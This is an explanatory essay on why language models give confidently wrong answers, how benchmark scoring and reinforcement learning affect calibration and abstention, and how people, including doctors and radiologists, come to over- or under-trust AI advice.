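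The scoring rule can change which model looks better. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. But if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, o4-mini scores −201 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −56, both lower than the 0 a model would get by always answering "I don't know".

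This explains well why developers have had little reason to fix the problem. It explains less directly what a model learns, because a leaderboard doesn't change a model's weights. Reinforcement learning does, and when the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the model gets the same incentive to guess during training. Developers can choose a different reward, though, and GPT-5-thinking-mini will decline to answer, which shows that ordinary leaderboards don't force every model to guess.

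### Certain about the wrong question

The guessing incentive explains invented birthdays better than it explains the car wash mistake. A model that hasn't learned a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so a better scoring rule could teach it not to answer. In the car wash question, the model may treat the task as getting a person 50 metres down the road. "Walk" is a good answer to that, so it would reasonably get a high probability. A penalty of 9 for wrong answers should discourage answers below 90% confidence, but it wouldn't stop a model that is 99% sure.

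Jo's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this account. The model's advice always matched the task it had written down, so the mistake came before it compared walking with driving.

A well-calibrated model has to allow for conditions it has missed. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to an answer, given its interpretation of the question, but that interpretation misses something decisive in three out of ten questions of this kind. The model will be right only about 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.99), so its confidence should be about 69%. Nothing in that interpretation justifies a figure that low. The model would have to learn from other questions how often its interpretations miss something decisive.

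Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The car wash question differs slightly because its wording contains enough information to work out the answer, but in both cases the model can have high confidence in its answer while misinterpreting what the user needs.

The log-odds that Li and colleagues measured show how strongly models can favour the wrong word. A score of *s* corresponds to a probability for "walk" of

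*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

if "walk" and "drive" are the only options. The six models that preferred walking had average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. The lowest converts to about 90% and the highest to more than 99.99%, or odds of about a million to one. Larger models were not consistently less sure than smaller ones.

These percentages compare the probabilities of two words in a reply that left no room for reasoning. They are not the models' estimates of how likely their advice was to be right. If asked for that estimate, a model might give 70%, and it might change its answer after writing out some reasoning. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, their probabilities gave little warning of the mistake.

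### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning can make models more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with verifiable feedback. Its average confidence on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence is higher than accuracy also rose, from 31.2 to 36.2 points.

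Ma and colleagues argue that this follows from the reward itself. The reward does not discourage certainty, and a model that has become certain on its training problems may stay certain on new ones that it gets wrong. Their proof concludes that the best strategy always puts all the probability on one correct solution, which is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions gets just as high a score.

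Asking a model to rate its confidence doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models' stated confidence clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers. If a model's stated confidence is 95% for almost every answer, a user can't use it to decide which answers to check.

Longer reasoning can help a lot when the model has a reliable procedure to follow. For example, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1 did it by spelling out the word. Reasoning is less helpful when the model has to recall a fact. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Reasoning generally reduced hallucinations, but longer reasoning didn't necessarily reduce them further, because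 models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

Web search made a bigger difference, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. But HalluHard measures errors rather than confidence, so these results don't show whether longer reasoning makes models better at judging their own answers.

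### Confidence in mistaken perception

RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India with 200 radiology cases, provides some evidence on whether a model's stated confidence falls when it misreads an image. For each case, the model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

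The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, while Claude Fable 5, the best of the 16 models, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and several would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open models and models trained specifically for medicine were especially bad at declining and attempted nearly every case.

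These models' confidence was therefore an unreliable guide to whether their answers were wrong. But reading an X-ray takes years of training, and a wrong diagnosis can come from poor medical knowledge as well as poor vision, so the result may not apply to tasks people find easy, such as reading a clock or following a tangled line.

The evidence on common sense is thinner. Li and colleagues recorded which option each model chose in their paired scenarios, but didn't ask the models how sure they were. Their data is more useful for checking whether a model repeats a mistake when asked the same question again.

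### Asking the same question again

If a model makes up a fact, it will often make up a different one next time, as with Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues based a simple check on this and tried it on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it kept the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so they may be off by a point.

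| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, so a leaderboard that counts only accuracy would rank every model lower for using it. More than a third of Opus 4.5's remaining answers were still wrong, because a model can repeat a false answer.

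Repeating the question helps much less with car wash mistakes, since most of the models in Opper's test were wrong all ten times. The log-odds may explain this. A model that gives "walk" a 90% probability has a 65% chance of saying "drive" at least once in ten attempts, but if the odds are a million to one in favor of "walk", the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

The paired scenarios show the same pattern in a stronger model. In 18% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 applied constraints that weren't there. Li and colleagues report that these errors gave it a wrong majority answer in 19 of the 100 scenarios. With seven answers per scenario, random errors would have produced a wrong majority in only about two. The model repeated the same mistakes, and most of them would have passed a consistency check.

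Some visual errors are just as stable, such as Claude Opus 4.7's reading of 3:00 as 12:15 in Fuego's experiments. Repeated sampling is good at detecting answers the model picks almost at random, but a misleading cue can push every attempt toward the same wrong answer. Rewording the question, or asking what would have to be true for the advice to work, tests something different, but such prompts can also make a model infer constraints that don't exist.

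### Models often know what they don't know

Models do have some useful information about their own reliability. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini normally answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the other 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it declined just 1.5%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its error rate rose by 55.9 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had mostly been declining questions it was likely to get wrong.

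Research on the internal workings of a model supports the same conclusion. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) summarises work by Anthropic, which found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar name activates another signal that switches this circuit off. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the signal can still switch the circuit off, and the model then makes up an answer. This is a plausible mechanism for some confident errors, though the evidence comes from one model and concerns facts about names.

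*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise concludes that the uncertainty signal already exists in the pretrained model. Training mainly improved how the model turned this signal into a stated number. The trained model still made errors, but it was more often uncertain when it did.

But the information is often too coarse. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 exactly how their answers would be scored, the models declined more questions as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Yet without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

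### Training models to hold back

Developers can train a model's stated confidence separately from its answers. Ma and colleagues had a model write its confidence after its solution, and rewarded the two separately. The reward for the confidence figure depended partly on how many of the model's attempts at the same problem were correct. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.435 to 0.128, while accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that first teaches a model to use a wider range of confidence figures and then applies reinforcement learning. This method improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

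Unlike a consistency check, this kind of training can detect mistakes that a model repeats every time, because it compares the answers with an answer key. If a model recommended walking in all eight attempts, its measured accuracy would be zero and the training would lower its confidence. It is unclear whether the model would then be less confident on a question with a new hidden constraint, since these results come mainly from mathematics and programming.

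Other methods reward abstaining more than a wrong answer. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this makes abstaining worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, whatever the subject. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

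Too large a penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline almost every question. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. Initially, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With penalties at a quarter or four fifths of this level, the model still answered nearly everything. With a penalty four times as large as the break-even level, it declined at least 99% of problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A well-calibrated model should still have answered those, so the model had learned to stop answering without learning which problems it could solve.

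Even so, frontier models have become much better at withholding false answers. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives zero for abstaining. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the company reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best score was 4.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44.

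Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 and answered 67% of questions correctly, which implies that it answered about 24% wrongly, or roughly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a far lower rate of 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that was still unreleased in November. Voss describes this as a share of all factual questions, but Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. Since Carbon got at least 45% right, its wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the total. The rate means little without the accuracy, because a model can lower it by declining almost every question. Even the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1%.

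Progress on factual questions may not carry over to hidden constraints. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer by training a small model to decline unanswerable questions and then name the missing information or ask for it. But the car wash question is answerable, and a model that overlooks the need to bring the car has no cue that anything is missing.

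## How people decide whether to trust an AI answer

People who get an answer from an AI model usually can't see the probability the model assigned to it, so they have to judge it by its wording and by what they have seen the model do before. With other people, past performance is a good guide. A student who has watched a tutor solve a hard calculus problem can safely assume that the tutor can also add fractions.

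The same assumption can fail with language models. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), models often pass one test of a concept but do badly on another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. For example, a model might define "metaphor" correctly but struggle to recognise metaphors in a text.

### From hard problems to easy ones

The assumption concerns a conditional probability, the chance of getting an easy problem right given success on a hard one:

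P(easy | hard) = P(easy and hard) / P(hard)

In a hypothetical example, 100 people and 100 AI models each attempt one hard problem and one easy one. In both groups, 50 solve the hard problem and 70 solve the easy one, but success on one problem is much more weakly correlated with success on the other among the models.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve both | 49 | 37 |
| Solve only the hard one | 1 | 13 |
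| Solve only the easy one | 21 | 33 |
| Solve neither | 29 | 17 |
| Chance of solving the easy one after solving the hard one | 49/50 = 98% | 37/50 = 74% |

A person who has solved the hard problem will almost certainly solve the easy one. For a model, solving the hard problem only raises the chance of solving the easy one from 70% to 74%. Someone who judges the models by human standards would expect one of the 50 models that solved the hard problem to fail the easy one, but 13 of them fail it.

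In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people make this mistake. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. People got 67% right on average, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82%. ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that many people failed than the others. This result covers only one old model and one test, and Zhou and colleagues found that models do make more errors on questions people find harder.

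Dreyfuss and Raux asked 1,133 participants to predict how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a problem. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed the problem, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They evidently realised that ChatGPT was different, but the correct reduction for ChatGPT was close to zero, so they adjusted only half as much as they should have. When they saw ChatGPT solve a problem, they also became more optimistic about its other answers if people find that problem hard.

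Practice helps people decide when to use an AI, at least when the choice is simple. In one experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and after each choice they saw whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both kinds. The best policy was to use the AI only for the harder problems. With equal numbers of easier and harder problems, this would solve 72% of them, compared with 66% for giving them all to the AI.

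When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy, which was to divide the work. When the experimenters presented it as a nameless black box, 15% gave it every problem and 73% found the best policy. In theory, someone who fully believes that an AI's abilities are structured like a person's should never settle on dividing the work, so even the 55% suggests that many people can unlearn the assumption. But participants had 60 rounds of immediate feedback on two colour-coded kinds of problem, which ordinary users don't get.

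In some respects, people expect a machine's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how a partner had done on the same questions. The partner was either a person or an AI with about the same accuracy on each topic. Participants who never saw their partner's results thought that an AI had got 3.0 more questions out of 12 right than they had themselves, compared with 0.8 more for a person.

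Other participants saw their partner's real score after each of 16 rounds. They still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. They also expected the AI's scores on the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar.

### How a better model can give worse results

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to the next. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

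For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to the first didn't change people's estimates for the second. When it did, the change usually made sense by human standards. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry lowered people's expectations for questions about metabolism. Wrong answers also changed people's minds more often than right ones did.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how these generalisations can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first model is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all three. If the user then asks each model the same number of questions on each subject they trust it with, the first gets all of them right,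 while the second, though more capable, gets two thirds right.

To test real models, they trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's beliefs, then compared the predictions with the answers of eight models. Each answer was scored by

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the predicted belief that the answer is right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong has an *α* of 1. Someone who needs to be 99% sure has an *α* of 99. Vafa and colleagues divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached. With *α* at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst (0.466). With *α* at 99, the order was reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

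The paper concludes that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The gap is only 0.013, and because of the division, a score with *α* at 99 depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, however few there are. GPT-4 therefore got no credit for making fewer mistakes. For both models, people would on average have given a wrong answer about a 60% chance of being right. This suggests that people are no better at spotting a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that they would have been better off with Alpaca.

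Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about the models. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a small November study of people correcting database queries, shows some signs of this. Some participants were more willing to trust a model with tasks they considered manageable. One used it "without doubt" for syntax questions because it had repeatedly done well on them. Repeated success on the same kind of task is a much better reason for trust than success on something harder. But trusting a model with a task because it looks manageable to a person still assumes that what is easy for people is easy for AI.

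### The consultant experiment

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals can tell which parts of their work a model is good at. The 758 participants, all Boston Consulting Group staff, had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) gives the main results.

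One assignment was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an initial test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half.

The other assignment was a brand strategy case with a right answer. The spreadsheet data alone pointed to the wrong conclusion, and the consultant had to notice clues in some interview notes to reach the right one. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues.

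| Brand strategy case | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompts | 60% |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

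Although the experiment was not published in a journal until March 2026, it used GPT-4, and a current model might well find the clues. It also included only one task of the second kind, which the researchers had designed to be beyond the model. It therefore shows that AI can make experienced people less accurate on work like their own, but not how often this happens. More recent experiments mostly use short questions, which are less informative about real work but let researchers change one feature of the advice at a time.

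### What readers infer from wording

Fluent, detailed answers make people more trusting, whether or not the answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants answers and explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. To measure how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants reached about 59% to 60%, while the models' own probabilities reached 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from their explanations.

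Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling which were right. People presumably take length as a sign of knowledge because a person who doesn't know a subject finds it hard to write 100 sensible words about it, but a language model can do this for almost any answer.

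Explanations can help people judge an AI answer if they notice when the explanation doesn't make sense. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. Clickable sources worked better, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones.

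Readers pay attention to stated doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people were willing to rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may not be reliable, but the difference between the first phrase and the last is far too large to be chance.

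It is less clear whether hedged answers lead to better decisions. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual probabilities. In the cases where the wording happened to match the probability, participants were better at judging which answers were right, but they didn't choose better answers themselves. The questions covered specialised subjects, and someone who learns that answer A is doubtful still doesn't know whether to choose B, C or D.

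In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions each. GPT-4o mini answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a third saw a figure for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words highlighted in red.

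Highlighting words made people agree with the model more. Showing figures for each step led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, as if the answer had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The figures may have been part of the problem, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. They also used a different method for each display, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences.

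### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Accepting a wrong answer isn't enough to show this bias, because someone who always follows a system that is right 95% of the time will be wrong 5% of the time, and that may be the best they can do.

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. For 40 of the wrong answers, the user can see something that contradicts the answer, such as a figure in the document they are working from. The same is true of 19 of the 950 right answers, perhaps because the document is out of date. Of the 59 contradicted answers, 40 are wrong (68%), compared with only 10 of the other 941 (about 1%). It is therefore sensible for a user to accept the 941 without checking, but accepting the 59 without checking shows automation bias.

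Much of what looks like blind trust is reasonable by this standard. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. They had little knowledge of their own, so overruling the model more often would probably have made their results worse.

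*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a clearer case of automation bias. Participants used language models to learn features of office software. ChatGPT directed one of them to a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist, and the participant kept trusting it even though the evidence against the answer was on the screen. Fourteen of the 16 participants assumed that another assistant was correct just because its answers were well formatted.

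It is less clear whether the consultants ignored contrary evidence. The interview notes contained evidence against GPT-4's conclusion, and it was not very hard to find, since 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right conclusion. But a consultant who never studied the notes closely had stopped looking for contrary evidence rather than ignored it. This may be the more common mistake in practice, because checking everything would use up much of the time that the AI saves.

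*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a user who relies on an AI for every task with an ideal user who knows in advance how reliable it is on each. Suppose the AI saves an hour on each of nine tasks but wastes five hours on a tenth. Using it for all ten saves four hours compared with not using it at all, while someone who knew which task to do without it would save nine. This helps explain why people keep relying on AI for every task. Doing so often leaves them better off, and they never see how much better they would have done by being selective.

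*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate and twice as confident. People who are this confident have little reason to start checking the advice.

### Rejecting good advice after a silly mistake

People can also trust an algorithm too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became reluctant to use a forecasting program after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They apparently gave more weight to the program's mistakes than to its better record.

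When a person makes a silly mistake, it is strong evidence that they can't solve harder problems. In the invented example of 100 people and 100 models, 30 of each failed the easy problem. Only 1 of those 30 people solved the hard one (3%), but 13 of the 30 models did (43%), not far below the 50% for all models. Rejecting every model that failed the easy problem would therefore have ruled out 13 of the 50 that could solve the hard one. If a model advises walking to the car wash, its other advice about errands deserves suspicion too, but the mistake is no reason to reject the model's mathematical proof if a proof checker has accepted it.

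Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice, to test the effect of silly mistakes. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its failures. Half saw answers that misunderstood the question in a way a person might, and half saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. For instance, if someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is more reasonable than one about baby food.

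The unreasonable answers reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Few people in either group then used the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 and 15 people).

Dreyfuss and Raux regard this reaction as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But the participants were judging an unfamiliar chatbot from a few examples, and one that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse in general. The experiment is good evidence that silly mistakes reduce trust more than reasonable ones do, but weaker evidence that people are wrong to react this way.

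A later experiment did not find the same effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

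The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 cents or more, so it doesn't rule out a small effect. Failing to draw a simple diagram may also seem less absurd than answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food.

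The bids also suggest that people reacted too little to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and didn't mind the risk, should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could do it well.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a tool whose abilities are unlike their own, as long as they can learn what it is good at. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation. Its limits are easy to learn because it accepts only a few kinds of input. A language model accepts almost any question, so its limits are much harder to learn.

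## Acting on AI recommendations when errors are costly

In medicine a wrong answer can kill a patient, and AI models now get exam scores that would make us trust a person a lot. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. These scores show only that the models can answer exam questions, whereas a new doctor with the same score has also examined patients and will almost certainly notice if one is struggling to breathe.

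### Exams without the familiar answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on seeing the expected answer. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should pick the new option, because the original answer is no longer listed.

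All six models did worse on the altered test. The only two reasoning models lost the fewest right answers, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three lost between 18 and 25 answers each. Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. That may be right, but no doctors took the altered test. Exam candidates learn that one of the listed answers is nearly always correct, and choosing "none" means ruling out every alternative, so people would probably lose some marks too.

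Newer models also depend on the answer choices. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions, with and without the choices. Without them, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without the choices, but still dropped from about 90% to about 66%. The two models with specialised medical training dropped the most, by 38 and 40 points.

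Part of this drop probably comes from how the questions were written. A question that asks which of the following treatments is best may have several defensible answers once the list is removed, but the grader accepted only the official one. Again, there is no human baseline. Still, a real consultation doesn't provide four options, one of which is guaranteed to be right, so the ordinary exam score overstates how well a model would do there, though it's hard to say by how much.

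Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, which suggests that many were in its training data. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without the choices. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, so memorization may not fully explain these gaps. Memorization can't explain most of the exam scores, because no model both reconstructed and correctly answered more than about a quarter of the questions.

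A better test would use real cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) does this, testing models on patients' own scans and judging them against what happened to the patients.

### Patients and doctors using AI advice

Even a model that gives good answers may not help the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, deciding what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

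| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants given a model did no better than the control group. A user may leave out an important symptom or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Neither standard benchmarks nor tests in which the models talked to simulated patients predicted the problem.

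The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models are also old, and current ones may generate better questions. The trial shows only that these three chatbots didn't help, not that they did harm. The decision that matters most to a patient is what to do next, and even on their own the models got it right only slightly more than half the time.

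Doctors should be better able to notice bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

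Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the effect in those three was probably about twice as large as the difference in averages.

But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice. Some of the difference may come from the help that doctors given wrong advice missed out on, and without a group that worked unaided, nobody can tell how much came from harm. The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, since every doctor had taken it. An AI that made serious errors in half of all cases would be far worse than any that a hospital would knowingly use.

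An experiment published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found an even larger effect in mammography. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

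| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In a later study of brain scans, false AI detections misled inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI on scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. The sample is small, but unlike the mammography experiment, this study included readings without AI by readers with similar experience.

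AI has also improved care in studies of real patients. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group. False alarms were about equally common. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but follow-up found slightly fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), although that difference could be due to chance.

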